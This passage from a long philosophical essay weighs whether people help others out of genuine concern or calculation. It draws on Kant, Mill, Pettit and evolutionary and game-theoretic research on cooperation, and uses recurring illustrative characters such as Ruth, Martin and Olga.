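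People were more likely to cooperate without calculating when observers could see how they decided. Observers trusted these uncalculating cooperators more than the calculating ones, and the uncalculating ones did turn out to be more trustworthy.

Later evidence is less clear. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated one central test from this work with 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original, and found no significant effect. They warn that failing to replicate one result does not necessarily cast doubt on the others in the same article. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, again found that helping without checking the cost was a sign of trustworthiness, but found only mixed evidence that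 observers trusted such helpers more, so ignoring the cost may be a better guide to character than most people realise.

Hoffman and colleagues also cite evidence that people cooperate more when they decide quickly, perhaps because they are generous until they have time to think. But *Registered replication report*, which repeated a well-known experiment on time pressure, found results that fit a simpler explanation, that the people who managed to answer within the time limit may have been more generous to begin with. If so, Olga could still learn something about Martin from a quick yes, but she couldn't make him more generous by hurrying him.

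Observers accept some kinds of calculation. Jordan and Kteily (2023), in *How Reputation Does (and Does Not) Drive People to Punish Without Looking*, asked Americans whether they would sign petitions to punish someone over a political issue, and whether they would first read articles opposing the petition. Across four studies with 10,343 people, evaluators from the same party thought better of those who signed, but they preferred signers who had read the opposing articles first.

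The difference probably lies in what people are calculating. The articles gave reasons to spare the person facing punishment, whereas the colleague who asks about the number of pages is thinking about his own evening. Hoffman and colleagues make a similar point that voters want politicians to consider how many people would die before starting a war, but not how it would affect their votes. Ruth, too, may stop to ask whether the owner wants her purse back, since that kind of hesitation is part of caring about the owner.

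### A selfish benefit or a selfish motive?

If people ignore the cost of helping more often when others can see them do it, they may be showing off. A man who lets the phone ring only because Olga is listening has already considered his own advantage, and he would answer it if she went out.

But an experiment that compares two groups can't show why any particular person acted as they did. Suppose 40 people in 100 help without looking when the observer can't see how they decide, and 50 in 100 do when the observer can. Being observed probably changed what ten of the 50 did, while the other 40 would have helped without looking anyway. Even those ten may not be scheming, since some people feel more ashamed of a mean thought when someone else is in the room, and others may want to put their partner at ease.

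People who help without calculating may all gain from the trust they win, and may even have acquired the habit because of it, without helping in order to be trusted. Jordan and colleagues also found that uncalculating helpers were more trustworthy than others, which gives some reason to doubt that everyone is pretending. If selfish people imitated these helpers perfectly, there would have been no such difference, and observers would learn nothing from seeing someone help without calculating.

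*Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2014) reports an experiment in which people divided a sum of money generously or meanly, and others then decided whether to trust them. Only some of those dividing the money knew from the start that their generosity might affect this decision. A generous choice won more trust when the person making it hadn't known this, and when the other person could be sure that the choice was real. Mean participants lied about their choice when they could, and went on to betray the people who trusted them.

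A helper who wants a reputation may also help in the wrong way. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* sets out a model in which people contribute to a joint project to win trust later. They win it because contributing requires a sacrifice, and the results would be the same if the project did nobody any good. So a man who wanted the ward to admire him might sit outside George's door all night when George would have preferred clean pyjamas. George would have a reason to care about this man's motive even if he were certain that the man would keep coming.

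### Kant's shopkeeper

Immanuel Kant thought that motives matter apart from anything they help us predict. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child, which is good business where there is plenty of trade. The customers are treated honestly, but Kant says this is not enough to show that the shopkeeper acts on principles of honesty. If he is honest only because it is profitable, his action agrees with duty but has no moral worth, meaning that it earns him no moral esteem. This would still be true if honesty were certain to remain profitable for the rest of his life.

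Kant's view also counts against Ruth, and Ines comes closer to his ideal. He describes people who are so sympathetic that they enjoy spreading happiness around them. He says their kindness deserves praise and encouragement but has no true moral worth. He then imagines that one of these people is so overcome by grief that he no longer feels anything for others. If this man still helps someone in need because it is his duty, his action has moral worth for the first time.

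Kant's reason is that sympathy leads to the right action only by luck. In Barbara Herman's example, someone sees a stranger struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum and feels an immediate urge to help. Acting on that urge would make this person an accomplice to a theft. That is a good reason to want more than sympathy from people. But Ruth can want the owner to have her purse back for the owner's sake and also refuse to do anything wrong to return it, and it seems harsh to give Ruth no credit for her concern for the owner.

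Help given from duty can also disappoint the person who receives it. The philosopher Michael Stocker (1976) imagines a patient who is bored after a long stay in hospital and is delighted when a man called Smith visits. When the patient thanks him, Smith insists that he came only because he thought it was his duty, and the patient gradually realises that he means it. The patient has had the same company, but it now seems worth less to him. Even if Smith deserves the esteem Kant would give him, the patient would have preferred a visitor who wanted to see him.

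Peter Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), observes how much of ordinary life depends on our reactions to other people's motives. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. If someone helps me out of goodwill, I will feel a gratitude that I wouldn't feel if the help were a side effect of some other plan.

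Hoffman and colleagues quote Kant on moral worth, and suggest that people care about motives because motives show who can be trusted to help when helping is not in their own interest. This may well be how people came to care about motives, but it doesn't show that they care only about predicting behavior. A widow who finds letters proving that her late husband married her for her money will be hurt, even though she no longer has any behavior of his to predict.

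### Friends who would have come anyway

In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), Philip Pettit tries to explain what the widow has lost. He distinguishes the help a friend gives from the friendship itself. You have someone's friendship only if he treats you well now and would still do so if things changed in various ways, for instance if you became dull or if richer people wanted his company. Pettit thinks honesty and respect make similar demands. Someone who tells you the truth only because it suits him today hasn't given you his honesty.

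Earlier, we asked what Martin would do if helping no longer benefited him in order to find out his motive. For Pettit, the answer is also part of what George wants from Martin: George wants him to be someone who would keep visiting even then. If Martin would have stayed away as soon as the visits became dull, George lacked this even in the weeks when they were fun.

Friendship has to allow for some limits on help. A man may reasonably drop a friend who turns out to be cruel, and nobody expects him to visit while his own house is on fire. Pettit's account of self-interest on standby implies that most people would reconsider long before things became that bad. Someone may still be a friend if he would stop visiting to keep his job, but not if he would stop for a reason as minor as the biscuits running out.

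A critic could object that George never receives the visits Martin would have made in other circumstances. If nothing changes, George gets the same Tuesday visits from a friend as from a man who comes for the biscuits. A friend also gives him the security of being able to be ill or bad-tempered without losing his visitor, but that is again a matter of prediction, and something other than friendship could provide the same security. Suppose a rich uncle sets up a fund that will pay Martin handsomely for every visit as long as George lives, and nothing can stop the payments. George can now count on Martin as much as on any friend, but he would hardly think that the payments had made Martin his friend.

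Pettit answers that the help has to come from the right kind of disposition in the friend. That seems correct, but it means reliability alone doesn't explain what George wants. He wants to matter to somebody, and the fund can't arrange that. A man who had never wanted to matter to anyone might be content with the paid visits, and it is hard to see how anyone could show him by argument that he was missing something.

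### Mill's rescuer

John Stuart Mill says in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that a man who saves someone from drowning does the right thing, whether he acts from duty or hopes for payment. Mill thinks the motive affects how we should judge the man, but not whether he did right. The rescued person is alive either way, and it would be strange to tell the rescuer that he should have waited until he had a better motive.

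A clergyman, J. Llewelyn Davies, replied with a harder case. A tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape, and the tyrant pulls him out to torture him. Surely this rescue is not right. In a later edition, Mill answered by distinguishing a motive from an intention. The intention is what the agent wills to do, and the motive is the feeling that makes him will it. The tyrant intends to torture his enemy, and pulling him out of the water is only the first step. By contrast, Ruth and Martin both intend to return a purse and then go home. Their motives differ, but this makes no difference to what they do, so Mill would say both acted rightly.

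Mill says that motives make a great difference to our opinion of the agent, especially if they reveal a lasting tendency to do useful or harmful things. This is close to Olga's interest in predicting what Martin will do. Kant doesn't say that the shopkeeper acted wrongly, since duty requires charging everyone the same price. Mill and Kant disagree less than they seem to, because Mill is mainly asking which acts are right and Kant is asking which acts deserve moral esteem.

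A rescue suits Mill's argument better than a hospital visit does. A drowning man wants to get out of the water, and a rescuer who is thinking about his fee can get him out as well as anyone. Stocker's patient wanted a visitor who was glad to see him. Smith came out of duty, so he could not give the patient that, however good his intentions. Whether two people have given the same help therefore depends on what the recipient wanted.

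### Institutions for knaves

People mostly want things from strangers that don't require the strangers to care about them. Hume advised anyone designing a system of government to assume that every man is a knave who pursues only his own interest. Kant went further in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), claiming that even a nation of devils could set up a working state if they were intelligent. With accurate scales, a reliable court and an inspector who opens the crates, Olga can buy apples from Martin without wondering what he thinks of her.

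Arrangements such as fixed prices and professional licences can even work better than concern for others. Kind people have favourites, and a shopkeeper who acted from love might undercharge his nephews and make up the difference by overcharging strangers. A fixed price protects a child he has never met from being overcharged. Most people would also rather have an operation from a surgeon who was afraid of losing her licence than from a devoted brother with no surgical training.

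But someone has to run the institutions. If the inspector is a knave as well, Martin can offer him a share of the profits, and a second inspector appointed to watch the first may want a share too. Rival officials, courts and newspapers can reduce the problem by watching one another, since each may gain by exposing the rest. Still, officials will be tempted by any bribe that would benefit both sides and stay secret, so the system is easier to run with a few who would refuse it anyway.

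Rules also work best for things that an outsider can check. Suppose the confused old woman with no relatives goes to live in a nursing home. The manager can find out whether she has had her lunch and her medicine, and can dismiss a nurse who forgets them. The manager will find it much harder to tell whether the nurse noticed that she was frightened, or moved her chair so that she could see the garden. The old woman can't complain, and nobody else will do it for her. A well-run home can give her most of what she needs even if the staff care only about their wages, but the rest depends on whether one of them cares about her.

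## Would natural selection favour concern for others or calculation?

It is not obvious how evolution could have produced people who gladly help others and get nothing for it, like a nurse who turns a confused old woman's chair towards the garden. Some writers have concluded that evolution produced no such people. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

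Hypocrisy depends on a person's motives, while natural selection acts on the effects of those motives. A strong desire for one's children to live can become common because parents who have it raise more surviving children, and many of them inherit it. A mother sitting up with a feverish baby wants the fever to go down, just as a thirsty person wants water, and she need not want to spread her genes.

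### Trivers on the emotions

In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), the biologist Robert Trivers argued that selection can favour helping unrelated individuals if the recipients tend to return the help later. He thought that in humans this works largely through emotions. People readily help those they like. Sympathy makes them more willing to help someone in a worse state, and gratitude makes them give back more when the help was worth more to them or the helper gave up more to provide it. Anger stops a generous person from continuing to give to someone who never gives anything back. Guilt leads a cheat to make amends before his partner abandons him.

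A woman who likes her neighbour may bring him soup throughout his illness because she wants him to get well. Her ancestors may have survived hard winters because the people they had fed were fond of them, but she needn't think about getting help in return when she makes the soup.

Trivers allowed that some of these feelings are faked. If people help those who seem sympathetic or sorry, a cheat can benefit by faking sympathy or remorse, and other people then benefit from getting better at detecting the pretence. Even when an emotion is sincere, we may not know what the person wants. Guilt may make a man want to repair the harm he has done, or it may only make him want to stop feeling guilty. To decide between these, we would need a reason why selection should favour one desire over the other when both lead to the same help.

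### Two designs for a parent

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson tried to give such a reason in *Unto Others* (1998). Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, approves of their focus on parental care. Looking after one's own children usually raises one's own fitness, so the argument doesn't depend on whether biological altruism exists. Selection has almost certainly shaped how parents behave, and human parents' desires seem to lead them to look after their children.

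Imagine two mothers. Helen has an ultimate desire for her son to do well. Judith ultimately wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, but she feels good when her son does well and bad when he is in trouble, and she believes that helping him will make her feel better. Sober and Wilson compare these designs in three ways:

- **Availability.** Selection can spread a design only if it has already appeared in some ancestor. Sober and Wilson see no reason to think that Helen's was less likely to appear. Judith can't feel bad about her son's illness without being able to think about how he is, so an ancestor like her already had much of what Helen needs.
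- **Cost.** Building and running a mind takes energy that the body could use for something else. Sober and Wilson see no reason to think that Helen's design takes more of it.
- **Reliability.** A parent who fails to help may have no grandchildren. Sober and Wilson think Helen's design is more reliable, and their case depends on this.

Sober and Wilson give four arguments about reliability. The first is that Judith will sometimes believe that her son is in trouble without feeling bad about it, and then she has no reason to help. The second is that her feelings have to be strong enough. Her son's welfare has to please her more than chocolate ice cream or having her temples massaged, which may take what they call "some tricky engineering".

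Stich replies that selection has solved the same problem elsewhere. A person who sees a tiger could simply have an ultimate desire to take protective action, but instead she feels fear, and much more than she would feel about stubbing her toe. Stich also credits the philosopher Edouard Machery with the point that Helen's motives need careful tuning too, because her desire for her son's welfare has to be strong enough to outweigh her other ultimate desires. Neither argument applies to a parent who feels nothing now but helps because she expects to feel bad later if she doesn't.

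Sober and Wilson's third argument is that a parent with both kinds of motive would be more reliable than a parent with one. If each motive works nine times out of ten, and they fail independently, both fail only one time in a hundred. But the motives are unlikely to be fully independent, since a mother who sleeps through the crying will not act on either. Stich objects instead that backups have drawbacks. People have only one heart and one liver, though a spare would sometimes save their lives.

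Stich takes the fourth argument much more seriously. Instrumental desires tend to disappear when satisfying them doesn't bring the expected result. Suppose Judith's son has a tantrum every time she tries to get a splinter out of his foot, and she ends up feeling worse. If she concludes that she used the wrong tweezers, she will try again with better ones. But if she concludes that helping him doesn't make her feel better, she loses her only reason for looking after him. A friend's theory or a run of bad luck might persuade her of the same thing. Helen's concern doesn't depend on any belief about how helping will make her feel, so she can't lose it in this way.

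### Beliefs that evidence cannot change

Stich thinks this argument is powerful but can be answered. Ordinary beliefs change when people get new evidence, but minds also seem to contain belief-like states that don't. According to Noam Chomsky, for example, people speak by following grammatical rules that they can't consciously inspect. Someone who adopts a completely mistaken theory of English grammar may go on speaking exactly as before. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke propose that young children have innate assumptions about physical objects, and that these still affect people's performance in experiments after they have learned a better theory.

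Judith's assumption that she will feel bad unless she helps her son might be like this. Neither her experience with the splinter nor her friend's theory would alter it. She would then look after her son as reliably as Helen, so selection could not favour Helen for being more reliable. Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson's argument fails to rule out this possibility, not that parents are like Judith.

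This is awkward for the tests we used on Ruth and Martin. We asked whether Ruth would still return the purse if she expected to feel nothing afterwards. If we told Judith that she would feel nothing after helping, she might sincerely agree, but she would still go to her son because of the fixed assumption. Her desire is instrumental by the definition used so far, because she has it only as a means to feeling better, and Stich agrees. Judith is a strange example of selfishness, though. An egoist who says that all parents are like her saves his thesis but must also admit that nothing a parent could learn about her own happiness would stop her from wanting to help.

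Schulz (2013), in *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?*, accepts that evolution can produce egoists who behave just like altruists, but argues that they would be only a temporary stage. He holds that deciding by using beliefs and desires is useful because it simplifies complicated problems. Judith's fixed assumption doesn't seem to simplify anything, since it leads from the same desire for pleasure to the same desire to help every time. Schulz therefore expects that her descendants would either come to want their children's good directly, like Helen, or help by reflex, without any desire.

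That is a reason to expect more Helens than Judiths, but not a very strong one. Evolution often leaves pointless detours in place. In a giraffe, for example, a nerve connecting the brain to the voice box runs all the way down the neck and back up. Judith's detour through pleasure might even be useful, if it lets her compare her son's needs with her own hunger and tiredness on a single scale.

### The cost of deciding

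Schulz (2016), in *Altruism, egoism, or neither*, argues that helpers who aren't egoists can often decide how to help more quickly, and with less attention and concentration. If her son is walking towards a pond, an unselfish mother has to work out how to stop him. A selfish mother whose beliefs are open to revision also has to work out whether stopping him is best for her.

But a selfish mother could avoid most of this work by forming a habit, as Martin did with the apples. Schulz accepts that the pressure to decide with little effort doesn't always lead to altruism. It can also produce animals that help by reflex, or that have learned to respond to reciprocation without caring about anyone's welfare. So his argument counts against a mind that calculates its own advantage every time, but it gives less reason to expect concern rather than habit.

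Concern has an advantage over habit when help can take many forms. A crying child may be hungry, have a splinter or have had a bad dream, and a mother who always responds with milk will often be wrong. Even an ultimate desire to stop hearing the crying would be a poor substitute for concern, because she could satisfy it by going out. A desire for the child to be well leads her to find out what is wrong.

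### The helper's decision problem

Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, apply this reasoning to helping in general. They call the question of whether to help another organism the helper's decision problem. An organism can solve this problem without knowing anything about fitness, but it needs some mechanism that leads it to help on roughly the right occasions.

Calculating exactly when to help others would be very hard. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates the modern evolutionary study of cooperation to William Hamilton's theory of kin selection (1964). Under Hamilton's rule, in its simplest form, selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *c* is the cost to the helper. For half-siblings *r* is a quarter, so a man's gift of food to his half-brother must help the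 half-brother more than four times as much as it harms the man. He would also have to account for how likely his half-brother is to return the favour, what the neighbours will think, and whether anybody punishes people who refuse. He can't do this calculation, so Piccinini and Schulz argue that selection must have relied on shortcuts that work well enough most of the time.

The oldest forms of helping without calculation involve no motives. Cells in a body often benefit other cells at their own expense, and much animal behaviour is automatic. Piccinini and Schulz conclude that the default explanation of why organisms help, if there is one, is that they do so without any motive. Many people have supposed that the default is egoism.

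For animals that have desires, Piccinini and Schulz classify motives by what the animal desires and by the kind of mechanism that produced the desire. They call a mechanism egoistic if it evolved only because it increased its owner's reproductive success, and altruistic if it evolved at least partly because it increased others'.

| What the desire is for | Altruistic or neutral source | Egoistic source |
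|---|---|---|
| Another's good | Classical altruism: a mother has an innate urge to comfort her crying baby | Non-classical altruism: a soldier has learned to care about his comrades |
| Neither person's good | Impersonal agency: a man defends his town because he wants adventure | Impersonal agency |
| One's own good | Egoism: a trader helps a customer to win more business | Egoism |

Each motive suits different conditions. Egoism is the most flexible, but it requires a lot of information, so it works best when the return is clear, as in a trade. Classical altruism suits cases that are easy to recognise, take little effort to deal with and are nearly always worth helping in, but are too varied for a reflex to handle. A needy child or partner is an example, and an injured member of the group may be another.

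Non-classical altruism comes between the two and suits conditions that change from one generation to the next but stay much the same within a lifetime. Wolves, vervet monkeys and vampire bats depend on their groups, but some members take without giving, and membership can change. An inborn desire to help everyone in the group would leave an animal open to exploitation, while calculating whether to help each time would be too difficult. The animal does better if it learns whom to care about, through bonding and through the rewards and punishments that others give it.

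Piccinini and Schulz add that a selfish animal would fail to give some help that selection favours. A childless uncle who feeds his nieces has no more children by doing so, but he helps spread the genes he shares with them. If his pleasures track only his own reproductive success, he won't feed them. Piccinini and Schulz think it unlikely that his pleasures would also track his relatives' success. But Judith's pleasures track her son's success, and a similar design could presumably give the uncle pleasure in seeing his nieces eat. Piccinini and Schulz accept that their argument isn't conclusive.

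### Is learned concern still altruistic?

Suppose a girl's parents praise her whenever she shares her toys with her brother. She might learn to share only when they are watching. Or she might come to want her brother to enjoy himself, and so keep sharing when her parents are out of the room.

Piccinini and Schulz would class the second girl as a non-classical altruist, because learning from rewards is an egoistic mechanism. They point out that sea slugs, which live alone, also learn from rewards. They also suggest that the difference between altruism and egoism is smaller than people think and may matter less morally.

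This gives too much importance to where the concern comes from. The mechanism is egoistic only in the biological sense. However the girl's concern began, it can be for the other person, as Martin's fondness for George can. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade because he has come to love his comrades isn't more selfish than a mother soothing her baby, although his love is learned and hers is innate.

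The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the framework more broadly, counting a desire to help as non-classical altruism even if it derives from a desire for the helper's own good. Martin's wish to return the purse for the reward would then be altruistic, and the term would no longer distinguish him from Ruth. Piccinini and Schulz's definition avoids this by covering only ultimate desires.

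The source still matters for predicting how long the concern will last. A desire that grew through reward might fade when the rewards stop, even if it is now a desire for another's good. Piccinini and Schulz predict that bonding and reward together can produce a willingness to help that lasts long after the encouragement ends. This is a hypothesis they hope others will test.

Reward also can't explain where concern first came from, because it only strengthens a desire that has already occurred. Piccinini and Schulz think the first desires to help were probably innate, since selfish reasoning would seldom have had enough information to produce them. They also allow that an animal might come to want to help someone by doing so repeatedly, much as people learn to ride a bicycle by practising. Culture may also play a part, since people praise different things in different places. Stich argues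 in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* that even if psychological altruism exists, evolution alone may not explain it.

### When selection acts on preferences

Economists have studied the same question with models in which people inherit preferences instead of fixed behaviour. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the method in 1992 to explain why people reciprocate. Each person chooses whatever best satisfies her preferences, but the points she earns determine how common her kind of preference becomes. Concern for a partner's points therefore spreads only if people who have it earn more points themselves than people who don't.

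Suppose pairs of farmers share a ditch, and each can work on it or be idle. The agent's points again come first.

| | Partner works | Partner is idle |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent works** | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| **Agent is idle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

A selfish farmer works if he expects his partner to work, and otherwise stays idle. In a valley where everyone expects idleness, everyone is idle and gets 3 points. Then Lena arrives, who counts her partner's points as much as her own. She works whatever she expects her partner to do, because working raises their combined points from 6 to 7 if her partner is idle and from 7 to 12 if her partner works.

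If Lena's partners can see what she is like, they know she will work, so they work too. She then gets 6 points while selfish pairs get 3, and preferences like hers spread. If her partners can't see this, they stay idle and she gets 2 points, so her preferences die out. With these numbers, she does better than her neighbours if partners recognise her in more than a quarter of her meetings, because 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) is greater than 3 when *q*, the share of meetings in which they recognise her, is above 1/4.

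Lena's visible concern for others doesn't help her in a prisoner's dilemma, because a selfish partner gains by cheating her whatever she does. The preferences that can spread in that game are closer to those of Gauthier's constrained maximizer, who cooperates only with people like herself. Unkind preferences can also be useful when they are visible. If others can see that a man will fight over a field whatever the consequences, they may let him have it without a fight.

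*Evolution of Preferences*, by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007), gives general results for randomly matched pairs. When people can see one another's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in the prisoner's dilemma used here means mutual cooperation. When they can't, a stable outcome must leave nobody able to earn more points by changing her own action. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo (2001) likewise found that selfish preferences tend to prevail when preferences are hidden and people meet at random in a large population. But Dekel and colleagues found that even a very small chance of seeing a partner's preferences can make some inefficient outcomes unstable, such as the idleness in Lena's valley.

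It therefore matters how visible real preferences are, and the experiments on spotting defectors suggest that strangers can see them only slightly. In these models, "selfish" means preferring whatever earns oneself more points. If points stand for surviving children, a mother who wants her son to live for his own sake has selfish preferences in this sense. In the models, a preference is also just a ranking of outcomes, and Helen and Judith may rank outcomes the same way.

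### Partly moral preferences

Random matching is a strong assumption, since people often deal with relatives, or with neighbours who had the same teachers. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, keep preferences hidden but let similar people meet more often than chance would bring them together. They find that selection then favours people who maximise

(1 − κ) × π(*x*, *y*) + κ × π(*x*, *x*).

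Here π(*x*, *y*) is what someone earns by doing *x* when her partner does *y*, so π(*x*, *x*) is what she would earn if her partner also did *x*. The number κ is the weight she gives to π(*x*, *x*). When κ is 0 she is purely selfish, and when it is 1 she considers only what would happen if both acted alike, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's ethics.

To see why the formula holds, suppose almost everyone does *y*, and a few newcomers inherit a preference that makes them do *x*. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and earns π(*x*, *x*); otherwise she earns π(*x*, *y*). Her average payoff is the expression above with σ in place of κ. So if people already maximise that expression with κ equal to σ, no small group of newcomers can earn more than they do.

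Suppose Ines is such a person and must leave Olga either good apples or rubbish. If she expects good eggs from Olga, good apples are worth 3 to her and rubbish is worth 5(1 − κ) + 1κ, or 5 − 4κ, so she is honest if κ is at least a half. If she expects rubbish, good apples are worth 3κ and rubbish is worth 1, so she is honest if κ is at least a third. Between siblings who each inherit their preferences from one parent at random, σ is a half, which is just enough for steady cooperation. Between strangers who meet purely by chance, it is 0, so Ines would cheat.

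The formula doesn't include Olga's points. Ines considers what she herself would get if Olga acted the same way, which is different from caring how Olga gets on. In this game she may behave exactly like Lena, so selection could favour either of them. The model shows that hidden preferences needn't become purely selfish, but selfishness may be replaced by a principle rather than by concern for others.

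It is also unclear how a single κ could be right for everyone a person deals with. She would need a high κ for her sister and a low one for a pedlar, and a compromise between the two would be wrong for both.

### Strangers one might meet again

People also help strangers they will probably never see again. Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow and colleagues (2011) try to explain this in *Evolution of Direct Reciprocity under Uncertainty*. They simulated pairs of agents, some of which would meet only once and others many times. The agents had only unreliable clues about which kind of meeting they were in. They evolved to cooperate even when they had good reason to believe that they would not meet again.

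Mistaking a lasting relationship for a single meeting can lose a trader far more than the opposite mistake. Suppose Olga, in her new country, trades with a man who cooperates until someone cheats him. If they will keep meeting, and each meeting counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, honesty is worth 30 points to her and cheating 14. If they will never meet again, honesty is worth 3 and cheating 5. She therefore loses 16 points if she treats a lasting relationship as a single meeting, and 2 if she makes the opposite mistake, so she does better by being honest whenever the chance of meeting again is above one in nine. If half the traders would cheat her whatever she did, the chance would have to be above one in six. If all the traders cooperated until cheated, but cheating one brought her 12 points instead of 5, it would have to be above one in two.

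But a selfish person who could do this sum would be generous as well. The model explains why people might be kind in meetings that turn out to be one-off, but it doesn't show whether they care about the other person. The two motives lead to different behaviour only when someone is sure that there will be no next time. A selfish person would then cheat, whereas someone who had inherited a general liking for cooperation might not. Selection could favour this liking if people were seldom sure, or if checking took too much effort. If they could often be sure, for example because the other person was dying, selection would favour those who cheated in such cases.

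Some researchers would call such kindness a mistake. Barclay and van Vugt, in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Human Prosociality*, include mistakes and by-products among the explanations of helping that don't depend on a benefit to the helper. Delton and colleagues would say that the tendency benefits the helper on average, even though a particular act doesn't. Similarly, fire insurance can be a good purchase even in a year without a fire.

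Matthew Zefferman (2014) makes a more serious objection in *Direct Reciprocity under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*. The model assumes that cooperating is best if a meeting will be repeated. But repeated games can settle into many patterns, including the one in which Martin and Olga both send rubbish for ever. If the traders in Olga's new country never trust a newcomer on the first day, her opening crate of good eggs is wasted however often they meet. Zefferman argues that people do better by learning the local customs than by cooperating automatically. He expects generosity to strangers to vary from one society to another, because people bring their local customs to a meeting even when nobody there could enforce them.

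## How does people's helping change when reward and circumstances change?

Watching Martin fill a crate every Friday reveals little about his motive, because Olga keeps giving him eggs. An experimenter can remove a return like this. If people then help less, the return mattered to at least some of them, but it could have mattered in several ways.

Martin helps as a strategy and stops when he no longer expects to gain. A vain man helps to look generous, to other people or to himself, so he helps less when nobody could tell that he had been mean. Ines follows norms, so she does what she thinks the situation requires of her. Nora wants other people to do well for their own sake but gives their good less weight than her own, so she stops when the sacrifice is too great. An experiment can distinguish these people only if it changes something that matters to some of them but not others.

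### Cooperation in the last round

Players in repeated games often stop cooperating near the end, as Martin would in the last week. But a player who would gladly cooperate with a cooperative partner may also stop if she expects her partner to cheat.

Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, separated the two. They had 180 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a 60 per cent chance of another round after each one. One player in each pair moved first. In the main version, both players chose separately for the case in which the current round was the last and the case in which the game went on. The second mover also chose separately for a partner who cooperated and a partner who defected. This showed what she would do in the last round if she knew her partner had cooperated, so fear of being cheated couldn't explain her choice.

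Each player got 22 points if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. A lone defector got 33 and the partner 10. By the reasoning we used for the apples and eggs, two players both known to be selfish can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least (33 − 22)/(33 − 15), or about 0.61. Reuben and Suetens set the chance just below that. A selfish player then had reason to cooperate only if she thought that some people would cooperate even in the last round, as in the model by Kreps and colleagues. Reuben and Suetens calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, it was enough for about 3 per cent of first movers to do so.

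Second movers chose to defect in every case 44 per cent of the time. Another 33 per cent of the time, they repaid cooperation while the game continued but defected in the last round, which Reuben and Suetens call reputation building. They defected against defectors but repaid cooperation whether or not it was the last round only 6 per cent of the time. There were only 30 second movers, so 6 per cent amounts to about two people.

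That last figure also understates how many people would cooperate with nothing to gain, because some second movers cooperated whatever their partner did and others followed less common strategies. Altogether, second movers repaid cooperation 48 per cent of the time while the game continued and 21 per cent of the time in the last round. The prospect of future rounds therefore accounts for more than half of the cooperation seen while the game continued, but it can't explain the cooperation in the last round.

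Reuben and Suetens go too far when they say that the reputation builders cooperated solely for strategic reasons. Suppose Nora moves second in the last round and her partner has cooperated. If she defects, she gains 11 points and her partner loses 12. She gives her own points a weight of 0.7 and her partner's 0.3, so her gain counts for 7.7 and her partner's loss for 3.6, and she defects. Anyone who gave their own points more than about 52 per cent of the weight would do the same. In earlier rounds Nora has all of Martin's reasons to cooperate, and her partner's gain is a further reason. She would probably count as a reputation builder, although she has an ultimate desire for her partner's good.

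The first movers' behaviour is harder to interpret because they had to choose without knowing what their partners would do. Their cooperation fell from 56 per cent in continuing rounds to 19 per cent in the last. Reuben and Suetens attribute this fall to first movers expecting second movers to defect. If so, some of those who stopped cooperating might have continued with a partner they trusted.

Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, studied a game in which two players can do each other favours at irregular intervals. In each round, the game randomly proposes a payoff for each player. The two payoffs add up to more than zero, but one may be negative, and either player can veto the proposal. Suppose a proposal would give Olga 80 points and take 30 from Martin. If this were the only round, Martin would veto it. If more rounds will follow, he may accept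 it in the hope that Olga will accept a loss for him later.

An altruist in this game should accept larger losses when the partner gains more. Someone who repays kindness should consider what the partner has accepted before, and a strategic player should consider what accepting will bring later. In an earlier version of the paper, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011) analysed the choices of 132 people and classed 74.2 per cent as strictly selfish. Another 19.2 per cent showed some concern for the partner's payoff, and 3.7 per cent responded to past kindness. The published version also concludes that most sacrifices were selfish and forward-looking, but finds that past kindness matters in a subtler way. Unlike the drop in cooperation in the last round, the percentages are about individuals. But someone with only a little concern for her partner could easily look strictly selfish over a short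 series of choices.

People also seem to expect this of each other. Johnsen and Kvaløy's *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?* (2014) used a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another, who can then repay the trust or keep the money. Some pairs knew they would play twice, while for others the second round was a surprise. Players anticipated strategic repayment.

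### Generous people among selfish ones

If cooperation in repeated games is mostly strategic, people who are generous elsewhere shouldn't cooperate much more than others when cooperation is rewarded. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) tested this in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, with 278 people who played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the version. On average, one move in eight came out as the opposite of what the player intended.

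Most of the players then played a dictator game, in which each divided $6 with a stranger who would take part later and had no say in the split. They gave $1.07 on average, and 45 per cent gave something. When the partner's benefit was only 3 units, a selfish player did best by defecting every time. In that version, people who gave money to the stranger also cooperated more. In the other three versions, where a selfish player could gain by cooperating, Dreber and colleagues found no reliable connection between giving and how often people cooperated. People who gave nothing were, if anything, less likely to defect every time.

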